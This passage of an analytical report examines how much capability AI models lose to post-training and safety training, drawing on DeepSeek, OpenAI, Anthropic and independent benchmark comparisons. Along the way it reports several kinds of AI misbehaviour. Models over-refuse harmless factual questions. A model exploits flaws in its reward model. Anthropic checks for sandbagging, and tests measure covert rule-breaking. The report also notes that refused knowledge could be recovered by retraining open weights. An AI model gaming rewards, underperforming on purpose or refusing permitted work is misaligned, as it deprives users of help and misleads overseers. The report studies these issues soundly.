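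| Training | AIME'24 average | AIME'24 pass@64 | AIME'25 average | AIME'25 pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of distillation only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Followed by more distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by almost 13 points on both exams and left pass@64 unchanged. Before this training, the model could solve 27 of the 30 AIME'24 problems in 64 attempts, and afterwards it solved them more consistently. That fits how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Yang and colleagues credit distillation with expanding what the model can solve, but the evidence is weak because pass@64 rose by only one problem on each exam.

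The same distinction applies to losses. The 32-billion-parameter model's fall from 83.8% to 81.4% could mean that it solves all the same problems slightly less reliably. More attempts per question would then recover most of the loss, but would take more computing time. Comparing pass@64 before and after the two later stages would be an easy way to check.

### The checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, is a nearly pure example of capability training. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its base model, V3-Base, with no fine-tuning beforehand. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place, but not for satisfying human preferences or for safety. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain large enough to hide almost any loss from later safety training. (The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave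 the final figure as 71.0%.) The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 with more training stages. A later version of the report gives scores for R1-Zero, R1 and three intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table shows their scores on Chinese SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions in Chinese.

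| Version | Starting point | Training | Chinese SimpleQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable worked solutions | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 66.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 63.7 |

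DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate reasoning examples and then went back to V3-Base to train Dev3 on them, so the five versions are not consecutive steps, despite the numbering. Only two comparisons show the same model before and after a stage. The score rose by 5.4 points from Dev1 to Dev2 and fell by 3.2 points from Dev3 to R1.

The 3.2-point fall is the most relevant here because the final stage included safety training. DeepSeek used one reward model for harmlessness, which scored the whole response, including the reasoning, and another for helpfulness, which scored only the final summary. It also continued to reward correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, so the fall reflects the combined effect of all these rewards.

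The rest of the table gives reason for caution about this result. Dev1 scored 7.6 points below R1-Zero, though neither had gone through the harmlessness training. Fine-tuning on a small set of mostly mathematical solutions evidently changed how the model handled factual questions more than the final stage did.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

DeepSeek explained the low final score in the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*. On Chinese SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, a general assistant that DeepSeek had trained earlier from the same base model, scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the gap mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training, and said that R1 could score over 70% without that training. The later version omits this explanation from its discussion of the results.

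If the 70% figure is right, safety training lowered the score by more than 6 points, about twice the net drop from Dev3 (66.9%) to R1 (63.7%). The rest of the final stage could have raised the score by more than 3 points, partly hiding that loss. However, DeepSeek does not explain how it arrived at 70%. It may have trained a version without the harmlessness reward, or it may have estimated how many of the refused questions R1 would have answered correctly.

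A benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers treats a refusal and a mistake alike. The score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on the questions answered

A model that answers every question and gets 63.7% right has the same score as a model that would get 70% right but refuses 9% of the questions at random, because 0.91 × 70% is 63.7%. The first model's score reflects gaps in its knowledge, while the second's is also lowered by refusals and so understates how many questions it could answer correctly.

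Other results fit the second description. On the English version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exams, R1 scored 91.8% and V3 scored 86.5%. If R1 had lost much factual knowledge, or knowledge of Chinese material in particular, its scores on these tests would probably have been lower too. These results are only indirect evidence, since R1 reasons before it answers, which may have helped it on both tests.

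The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A developer can probably undo refusals by changing the safety data, but missing knowledge has to come from more training or an outside source such as a search engine. Expressing a loss from refusals as a compute multiple makes little sense, because a larger pretraining run would not make a model answer a question that its safety training taught it to refuse. Refused knowledge still matters for security because it remains in the weights, where someone who retrains an open model may be able to recover it.

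Refusals and wrong answers both fail the user, but a refusal doesn't mislead anyone. Whether a refusal is justified depends on the question. Short factual questions with one agreed answer are rarely dangerous, so many of R1's refusals may have been false refusals of the kind that Meta counted for Llama. DeepSeek does not list the questions. Publishing the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions next to the total score would largely separate the effect of refusals from that of wrong answers. Testers also need to know whether they are using DeepSeek's official service, which has a risk-control system separate from R1's own training.

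### Costs of readability and helpfulness

DeepSeek measured another tradeoff more directly. To stop R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning, it added a language-consistency reward to the accuracy reward. The language reward equals the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. If the accuracy reward for a correct answer is 1, a correct answer with 80% of its reasoning in the intended language earns 1.8 in total, and a wrong answer with all of its reasoning in that language earns 1.

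DeepSeek trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters with and without the reward. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. *DeepSeek-R1* shows these results as curves and gives no figure for the drop in coding scores, and such a small difference between two runs of a small model could easily be chance. DeepSeek calls the reward a form of alignment because people prefer readable reasoning. By that definition, the drop is an alignment tax, and the comparison isolates the reward's effect well, but it has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

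Helpfulness training can also reduce ability. DeepSeek shows a training run in which the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. If R1's programming performance had dropped in its final stage, which used both helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, a reader might have blamed the harmlessness reward for a drop caused by the helpfulness reward. R1 in fact finished with a much higher Codeforces rating than R1-Zero, 2,029 against 1,444.

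### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek has since changed its method, making "before" and "after" less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic tool use, and instruction following. Each specialist starts from the base model and is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then merges the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline.

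In this method, the merged model writes its own answers, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each next word toward those of the specialists. The quantity to minimize is:

loss = Σ wᵢ × D(merged model ‖ specialist i)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives specialist i according to its importance. The earlier recipe trained one model on several kinds of reward at once. Here DeepSeek trains the specialists separately, and conflicts between them arise when it merges them.

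The merged version of such a model is most naturally compared with its own specialists. If it does worse at mathematics than the mathematics specialist, the difference is the loss from combining skills, much like the loss that Alibaba accepted for Qwen3. A developer could also use this design to measure an alignment tax by training a safety specialist, merging the models once with it and once without, and comparing the results. DeepSeek does not include safety among its examples of specialist areas.

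The V4 report gives scores for the base models on 24 benchmarks, all run in one internal framework with the same settings. Comparing them with the released model's scores takes some care because V4 has three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained each level with its own length penalty, and the highest also adds an instruction to be extremely thorough. The released model therefore has up to three scores on a test, and the gain or loss since pretraining depends on which one a reader uses.

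Stage names are even less informative for the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek says the model's post-training involves "no algorithmic innovation" and follows the usual order of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The substantive changes were in the data and tasks, which DeepSeek generated automatically on a large scale. Two DeepSeek models can therefore go through stages with the same names and learn quite different things, so a loss measured after reinforcement learning in one model is a poor guide to the loss in the other.

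### What outsiders can rerun

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, but its list of released models does not include Dev3. Outsiders can therefore run R1 on Chinese SimpleQA and count the refusals, but they can't repeat the comparison with Dev3 that shows a drop of 3.2 points.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes much more about its Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 models, including the training data, the code and checkpoints from each stage of post-training. An outsider can use these to test successive checkpoints with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit, and count refusals separately from mistakes. Someone with enough computing power can also repeat a stage with the safety examples removed. This would measure the alignment tax at one stage of one recipe without relying on the developer's figures.

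The table lists the losses in the Qwen3 and R1 reports by stage. The Qwen3 figures are for the 32-billion-parameter model in thinking mode.

| Report | Stages compared | Largest reported loss | Was it safety training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Reasoning RL to mode fusion | AIME'24, 1.9 points | No |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Mode fusion to general RL | LiveCodeBench, 1.5 points | Not among the stated goals |
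| *DeepSeek-R1* | With and without the language-consistency reward | Coding, slight, no figure | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Dev3 to R1 | Chinese SimpleQA, 3.2 points | Partly |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first version | R1 with safety training and DeepSeek's figure for R1 without it | Chinese SimpleQA, more than 6 points, mainly from refusals | Yes |

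## Models with and without safety training in closed developers' reports

DeepSeek's estimate that safety training lowered R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA by more than 6 points depends on a score for R1 without that training. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are closed, routinely build versions without safety training to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can't run these versions, so the only available scores are those the companies publish, and many of those can't be used to compare models with and without safety training. The best exception is OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 79.6% on a test of general knowledge without safety training and 79.5% with it.

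### Why developers test a model without safety training

Helpful-only and released models have both had assistant training, so a gap between their scores is more likely to come from safety training than a gap between the base and released models' scores is. In the earlier example, mathematics training raised a base model's score from 60 to 68, and safety training then lowered it to 65. Comparing the released model with the helpful-only model shows this 3-point loss, whereas comparing it with the base model shows a 5-point gain.

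Comparing models with and without safety training isolates the effect of that training only if the developer otherwise trained them in the same way. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) uses the term "pre-mitigation" for research versions without the additional safety training of its launched models, but says these versions also have "different post-training procedures". Part of any gap may come from those other differences. The comparison can also miss some of the ability lost to safety measures. OpenAI filters harmful material out of its pretraining data, and if both versions share that pretraining, the gap between their scores won't show any ability lost to the filter.

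Developers build models without safety training to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. Refusals can make a capable model look harmless, even though a determined user might later get around them. OpenAI says it tries to test the "worst known case" and uses custom training, prompting and tools to bring out a model's abilities. Under its rules at the time, it could release a model only if the risk after safety measures was "medium" or lower.

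The tasks are therefore narrow, covering weapons, hacking, persuasion and a model's ability to work on its own. Developers deciding whether to release a model need to know if it can find the error in a laboratory procedure. Because the decision doesn't depend on whether safety training has made the model a slightly worse translator, they can evaluate it properly without ever reporting how safety training makes the model worse for ordinary users.

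### OpenAI's scores before and after safety training

OpenAI tested models with and without safety training for o1 and again for the smaller o3-mini, which it describes in its 2025 *o3-mini system card*. The table shows the pairs of scores available from the two models' system cards. Some scores are calculated from differences that OpenAI reports between models.

| Test | Model | Without safety training | With safety training | Change (points) |
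|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of 14 languages | o3-mini | 79.6% | 79.5% | −0.1 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in laboratory procedures | o3-mini | 18% | 23% | +5 |
| ProtocolQA | o1 | 6 points above GPT-4o | 8 points above GPT-4o | +2 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple-choice | o3-mini | 68% | 63% or less | −5 or more |
| MLE-bench, medals in data science competitions | o1 | 27% | 24% | −3 |
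| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | o1-preview | 41.3% | 41.3% | 0 |
| Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MakeMePay, persuading another model to pay | o1 | 24% | 27% | +3 |

The changes go in both directions, and most are too small to mean much. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so o3-mini's gain of 5 points is about five questions. If the two versions differed on one question in five, chance alone would typically move the result by about 4 points. The loss on MLE-bench is two competitions out of 75. On MakeMePay, o1 received payments more often after safety training but collected a smaller share of the available money (4% compared with 5%), so the direction of the change depends on the measure.

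Results also differed between the two laboratory tests. Both are about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but o3-mini's score rose by 5 points on one and fell by at least 5 on the other. OpenAI describes the models' scores on the multiple-choice test as roughly the same.

Two versions of a model can get equal scores even if their abilities differ. Both versions of o3-mini scored zero on the staff code changes, so that test could not show a drop from safety training. OpenAI attributes the zeros to poor instruction following and confusion about the format for using tools. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave each model five attempts at a problem and averaged only the attempts that produced a usable repair. A model with two correct repairs, one wrong repair and two attempts without a usable repair would get 67% for that problem, despite solving it on only 40% of its attempts. If safety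 training had made o1-preview fail to produce a usable repair more often, its score might barely have changed.

Elicitation can affect scores far more than any of these gaps. OpenAI reports that o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with a public set of tools and 61% with OpenAI's own, although the two runs used slightly different checkpoints. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argues that o1's scores on many of the danger tests were too low to take seriously, and that the card largely did not test the released model. OpenAI says it tested a near-final version. If poor tools or prompts lower both versions' scores, the two scores can be close even when safety training has weakened the model somewhat.

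### The multilingual MMLU scores

The MMLU comparison for o3-mini is the most useful for ordinary users because it is large and does not test dangerous capabilities. Professional translators put the test into 14 languages. OpenAI gave both versions the questions without worked examples and let them reason before answering. The table shows the four largest falls and the two largest rises in score.

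| Language | Without safety training (%) | With safety training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 62.64 | 61.64 | −1.00 |
| Spanish | 83.39 | 82.89 | −0.50 |
| Korean | 81.78 | 81.58 | −0.20 |
| Swahili | 71.83 | 71.67 | −0.16 |
| Japanese | 82.14 | 82.27 | +0.13 |
| Hindi | 79.82 | 79.96 | +0.14 |
| Average of all 14 | 79.62 | 79.48 | −0.14 |

Scores fell in eight languages, rose in five and stayed the same in German. OpenAI gives no margin of error, but a rough one follows from the spread of the 14 changes, which have a standard deviation of 0.30 points:

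standard error = 0.30 / √14 ≈ 0.08 points

95% interval = −0.14 ± 2.16 × 0.08 ≈ −0.31 to +0.03 points

The same method applied to GPT-4's exams gave an interval about fifteen times wider. The interval here is somewhat too narrow, because the 14 tests are translations of the same questions and so are not independent. Even so, a loss of a whole point on this test looks unlikely.

Yoruba accounts for about half of the total loss. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and if the two versions differed on one in five of them, chance would typically move a language's score by about 0.4 points. A fall of 1 point would be unusual for a language picked in advance, but it is less surprising as the worst result among 14 languages. Safety training might do more harm in languages that a model knows less well. o3-mini's lowest score was in Yoruba, which fits that explanation, but its score fell by only 0.16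 points in Swahili, where it scored next lowest.

Safety training barely lowered one small model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The result doesn't extend to writing, programming or calibration, where the harm could be larger. MMLU is also a poor test of refusals, since few of its questions would give a model reason to refuse.

### When the safety-trained model refuses

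OpenAI left out some scores for the safety-trained models because those models refused the tasks. In one test, biologists compared models' answers to questions about biological threats with human experts' answers. OpenAI published overall results only for the versions without safety training, since the safety-trained versions consistently refused some kinds of question. In another test, people chose the more persuasive of two political messages. The version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the safety-trained version refused to write the messages.

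If OpenAI had scored these refusals as failures, they would probably be among the largest drops in either card, without reflecting any loss of ability. Leaving them out makes the remaining pairs a better measure of how safety training affects ability, though they then reflect less accurately what users can get from the released model.

Refusals affect some of the scores that OpenAI kept. OpenAI says that o1-preview did worse on parts of a set of software tasks because it refused them, and that the model frequently declined to build a copy of the interface that other programs use to access OpenAI's models. Readers can't calculate the size of this effect for any of the o1 models because OpenAI plotted only the version of each model with the higher success rate, to make its chart easier to read.

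In other cases the cause is unclear. OpenAI had models do biology tasks through a web browser, and o3-mini succeeded at ordering DNA 92% of the time without safety training and 0% with it. Refusals could explain the difference, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, and the safety-trained o1-mini succeeded every time. On a task that used a different set of tools to find a published genome in a public database, o1-preview scored 0% without safety training and 100% with it. Safety training is unlikely to have taught it to use a database, so something else about the two versions or the test runs must have differed. The same could be true of any other pair in these cards.

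(The number of runs is also uncertain. OpenAI says that each figure comes from ten, but 83% and 92% are impossible with ten runs and fit twelve.)

All these pairs date from the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI moved to a second version with its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, so the pairs for o1 and o3-mini are not evidence that its cards for 2026 models still include such comparisons.

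### Anthropic's snapshots and highest scores

Anthropic tests "snapshots", copies of a model saved at different points in training. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tested several snapshots with harmlessness training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. These were enough to compare the model with and without harmlessness training, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives ordinary benchmark scores for the final version unless it states otherwise, and for each automated test of biological risk it gives the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

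When a report gives only the highest score across helpful-only snapshots and the released model, readers can't calculate the difference between them. For example, the highest score for Opus 4.6 on a set of virology questions with images was 48.3%. If a helpful-only snapshot achieved that, the released model might have scored 48% or 30%. If the released model achieved it, safety training may not have lowered the score on this test, or the helpful-only snapshots may have been worse for some other reason.

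Taking the highest of several scores also tends to overstate ability. If five snapshots are equally able and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Anthropic can reasonably accept this error when it wants to rule out a dangerous ability, but it would be a problem in an estimate of the alignment tax, where both models need the same number of tries.

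Anthropic comes closer to a comparison in its account of trials with human participants. These trials take a long time, so it ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. It says the automated tests gave it confidence that this version and the released model had comparable abilities relevant to risk. This is some evidence that harmlessness training did not greatly reduce those particular abilities. However, Anthropic gives no figure, and the two versions also differed in how far training had progressed.

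For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again ran the automated tests of chemical and biological risk on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test (*System Card*, June 2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) summarizes hacking tests with and without safeguards. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests without safeguards, and the two models did about equally well with them. If the tests were the same, the safeguards must have lowered the newer model's scores by more, but the summary doesn't give the size of either drop. "Safeguards" can also include filters outside the model, like Meta's Llama Guard, which block answers without changing the model's abilities.

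### Scores that fell during Claude's training

Anthropic looked for abilities that got worse as it trained Opus 4.6. It was worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to avoid stricter safeguards. It compared successive snapshots of the model on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one.

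| Number of tasks | Subject | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk | Later snapshots with harmlessness training refused more often |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk | Refusals were rare; probably harmless variation in behaviour |
| 2 | AI research | Scores were near the maximum, and models could exploit the scoring |
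| 1 | Hacking | A quirk that appeared only in shorter contexts |

Refusals caused the drop on three of the tasks, since the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse them and scored highly. DeepSeek's readers have no such comparison for Chinese SimpleQA. Refusals can't be the main reason for the drop on two other tasks, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet clearly understand what happened. Those two are the best candidates for a real loss of ability, but a loss could come from any part of the training between the snapshots.

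An automated check of 1,000 test transcripts, with human review of the suspicious ones, found no explicit sandbagging, though Anthropic acknowledges that the check could have missed a subtle form. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of refusal during two biology tests. Accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that a tendency to refuse was not lowering those scores.

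The other 190 or so tasks may also have been affected, because Anthropic selected a task only if the earlier snapshot's 30th percentile score was above the later snapshot's 70th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both snapshots, the average must fall by more than about one standard deviation to meet this test, which is 10 points if repeated attempts have a standard deviation of 10. A loss of 2 points on every task would mostly go undetected, and the reports on Qwen3 and R1 give reason to expect a loss of about that size.

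### Capability after alignment training in two studies

Developers sometimes study alignment training in separate, controlled experiments. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes one on a model the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training in mathematics, programming and question answering.

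OpenAI tested the finished models on GPQA Diamond and Codeforces programming problems. It reports that all three performed as expected for their size, with no significant differences in general capability. The design is good because the copy with the bad examples shows whether an effect comes from the content of the documents or just from extra training.

But OpenAI published no capability scores, and "no significant difference" may be compatible with a fairly large loss. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If each model answered each question once and two models differed on one question in five, their scores would have to be more than about 6 points apart for the difference to be significant. Averaging several attempts would make the test more precise, but OpenAI does not say how many it made.

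The benefit was also small. The documents affected answers to questions similar to the training material but did not meaningfully improve the model's behaviour in more realistic tests. A method that changes behaviour so little would probably not reduce ability much either. OpenAI left safety training out of the later stages to avoid obscuring the documents' effect, so all three copies are in practice helpful-only models. The result therefore does not show how much ability a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

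Some of the behavioural tests came from an anti-scheming study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. These tests measure how often a model takes covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Although they don't measure capability, a lower rate of covert actions can affect capability scores. If a model had been underperforming on purpose and alignment training stopped it, its score would rise without any gain in ability, and the measured alignment tax would be negative.

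## Independent comparisons of open base and post-trained models

Outside researchers can also compare the base and post-trained versions of open-weight models, using their own questions, prompts and scoring. Their results vary more than the developers' results. With 20 attempts per problem, some large base models solved more school mathematics problems than the assistants built from them. In another experiment, safety training lowered a reasoning model's average score by 7 or 31 points, depending on the safety data.

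### Base models with twenty attempts

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models in base and post-trained pairs, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They scored the models by pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 answers is correct. The table shows some of the results. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, Math-500 contains harder ones, and MedCalc has more than 1,000 clinical calculations.

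| Test | Model | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, eight worked examples | Llama 3 70B | 95.4 | 91.5 | −3.9 |
| GSM8K, eight worked examples | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.1 | 95.8 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K, eight worked examples | Kimi K2 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| Math-500 | Llama 3 3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 |
| Math-500 | SmolLM 3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 |
| Math-500 | Kimi K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 |
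| MedCalc, no examples | Llama 3 70B | 51.7 | 44.9 | −6.8 |
| MedCalc, no examples | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | +2.8 |
| MedCalc, no examples | Kimi K2 | 76.2 | 70.1 | −6.1 |

The losses on GSM8K are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest one, Llama's 3.9 points. The test has 1,319 problems, and the results of two models that score 95.4% and 91.5% can differ on at most 13% of them, so chance would typically move the gap by 1 point or less. DeepSeek's loss of 1.3 points could more easily be due to chance.

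Small models gained a lot on Math-500, while the largest gained little or nothing. Munjal and colleagues conclude that large base models already have much of the reasoning these tests require. That is plausible, but pass@20 is a lenient test of a base model and can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Why the number of attempts changes the ranking

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

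chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This chance rises quickly even when p is low. Suppose a base model and an assistant each try 100 problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 30% chance of solving any one of 95 problems, and the assistant has a 90% chance of solving any one of 90. Neither ever solves its remaining problems.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it can solve | 95 | 90 |
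| Chance of solving each of those on one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Average score with one attempt | 28.5% | 81% |
| Pass@20 | 94.9% | 90% |

The assistant is far better for someone who asks once, and the base model is slightly better for someone who can check 20 answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but a student with a homework problem usually can't. Pass@20 also counts lucky guesses as successes. On questions with four options, random guessing has a 99.7% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 20 attempts.

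The studies of calibration suggest that post-training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. If an assistant gives nearly the same wrong answer every time, 19 further attempts hardly help. Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3 is consistent with this, since reinforcement learning raised average scores in mathematics but not pass@64. In the example above, the assistant can also no longer solve five of the problems at all, a loss that would be visible in pass@20 but not in the ordinary score.

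However, Munjal and colleagues sampled the two versions differently. For base models, they took the most likely first words of an answer and completed each one separately, which guarantees varied openings. For post-trained models, they sampled at random, which may have produced many answers that began alike. Part of the base models' advantage may therefore come from the sampling method. The researchers leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

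In their most dramatic result, the post-trained Llama 3 70B scored about 58% on GSM8K without worked examples, 32.7 points below its base model. With eight examples, it scored 91.5%. Munjal and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models depend more on examples. But the result is hard to believe, because a model that can solve nine in ten school mathematics problems with examples should not fail all 20 attempts at four in ten without them. The scoring program may have failed to find some of its answers.

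The same paper shows how much a grader can distort the comparison. On Math-500, the post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model under a standard grader, but only 0.8 points below under a second grader that was better at recognizing equivalent mathematical expressions. For Kimi K2, changing the grader reversed the order of the base and post-trained versions.

On MedCalc, base models did better in six of eight pairs, which resembles what Nori and colleagues found for GPT-4 on medical questions. But two of the six results need checking. The paper reports identical scores for the base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B in six of the seven categories of calculation, although the models come from different developers. This may be a copying error, and these two pairs have the largest gaps in the table, at 33 and 23 points. Without them, base models did better in four of six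 pairs.

Other independent tests favour post-trained models. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can reproduce statistics about the American population, such as how rates of diabetes vary with age and income. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 94 tasks, using the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. The post-trained version did as well or better in all five pairs. Most scores were very low, though, so post-training could not have lowered them much.

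### Counting the answers that change

Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after post-training:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but the second time the model misses 12 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 12 it had missed. If the new errors are in history and the new correct answers are in algebra, the model is now a worse assistant for a history student.

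Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these two kinds of change separately for nearly 30 pairs of models, calling the first forgetting and the second backward transfer. They argue for separate counts because facts are not interchangeable. Remembering one American president, for example, does not make up for forgetting another.

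Some changes on a multiple-choice test come from guessing, so they subtract an estimate of these. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent:

losses from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example, with four options, lucky guesses account for 10 of the 70 right answers before training. Since 30% of answers are wrong after training, about 3 of those 10 would become wrong, which explains 3 of the 12 losses and leaves 9 unexplained. The same calculation leaves 9 of the 12 gains unexplained.

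This correction doesn't remove all the effects of chance. The models generated their reasoning with some randomness, so a model can reason correctly on one attempt and make a mistake on the next. If a model solved every question 80% of the time, running it twice without any training would turn 16% of the answers from right to wrong, and the correction would remove only about 1 percentage point of that. The real effect must be much smaller, because Harmon and colleagues found very little forgetting in models that had received only light additional training. Running each base model twice would have measured this effect directly.

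The main comparison of base models with their assistant versions used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 12 public benchmarks, divided into about 100 subjects. The researchers found substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate forgetting, which was greater in the categories they call culture and knowledge. Larger models showed less forgetting. Base models given reasoning training showed similar forgetting and larger gains.

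Two details of the tests weaken these findings somewhat. The culture category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics subjects, the base models answered directly after seeing worked examples, while the post-trained models reasoned first, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from the reasoning step. The researchers think that gains often reflect better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

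Losses can also come from elicitation. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a Python program, where the scoring program might miss them. Others answered with a number when the options were numbers and the test required a letter. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics appeared to lose a great deal of knowledge in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced text in random languages. These failures would annoy a user, but they don't show that the models have lost the knowledge needed to answer.

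Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost answers by averaging the weights of two versions of a model. This often raised accuracy in the calibration study by Hu and colleagues, but in Harmon and colleagues' tests only one of the three models improved, and only slightly. Blending a coding model with its base model made it worse, and one blend of a reasoning model repeated words until it ran out of space without answering. The researchers suggest that further training had moved the versions too far apart for averaging to work.

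### Losses outside factual knowledge

Most studies of forgetting test facts and reasoning, but an assistant can get worse in other ways. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures three groups of abilities: what a model can do when prompted well; what it does by default, including refusals and length of answers; and how reliably it follows a required procedure, including using tools and citing sources. It draws on 28 benchmarks with about 19,300 questions.

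The researchers started with seven models that were already assistants, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained them further on legal or medical material, using 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 126,000 preference examples for DPO, and tested each resulting model three times. The study therefore measures the effect of a company adapting someone else's assistant, not the effect of the original post-training.

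After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its score for working reliably in several languages fell by 16.4%, while its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The wider set of tests is useful because someone using only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed the loss. The percentages are relative to the original scores, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 80 to about 67.

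Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses on average. DPO caused smaller losses and, when applied after fine-tuning, recovered some of what fine-tuning had lost. By contrast, preference training usually harmed calibration more than fine-tuning did. Both findings can hold because a model can keep its abilities while becoming overconfident.

Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting, but whether a change is harmful can depend on the user. The Qwen model's answers also became 4.3% less wordy, which many lawyers would welcome.

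### Safety training for reasoning models

None of the comparisons so far isolates safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Safety Tax*, where they fine-tuned each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. Two of the models, s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, were both built from the assistant Qwen-32B-instruct. The third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was built from a Qwen2.5 base model, as Harmon and colleagues note.

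The researchers used two safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain includes long reasoning before each safe answer. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, the model they studied most closely.

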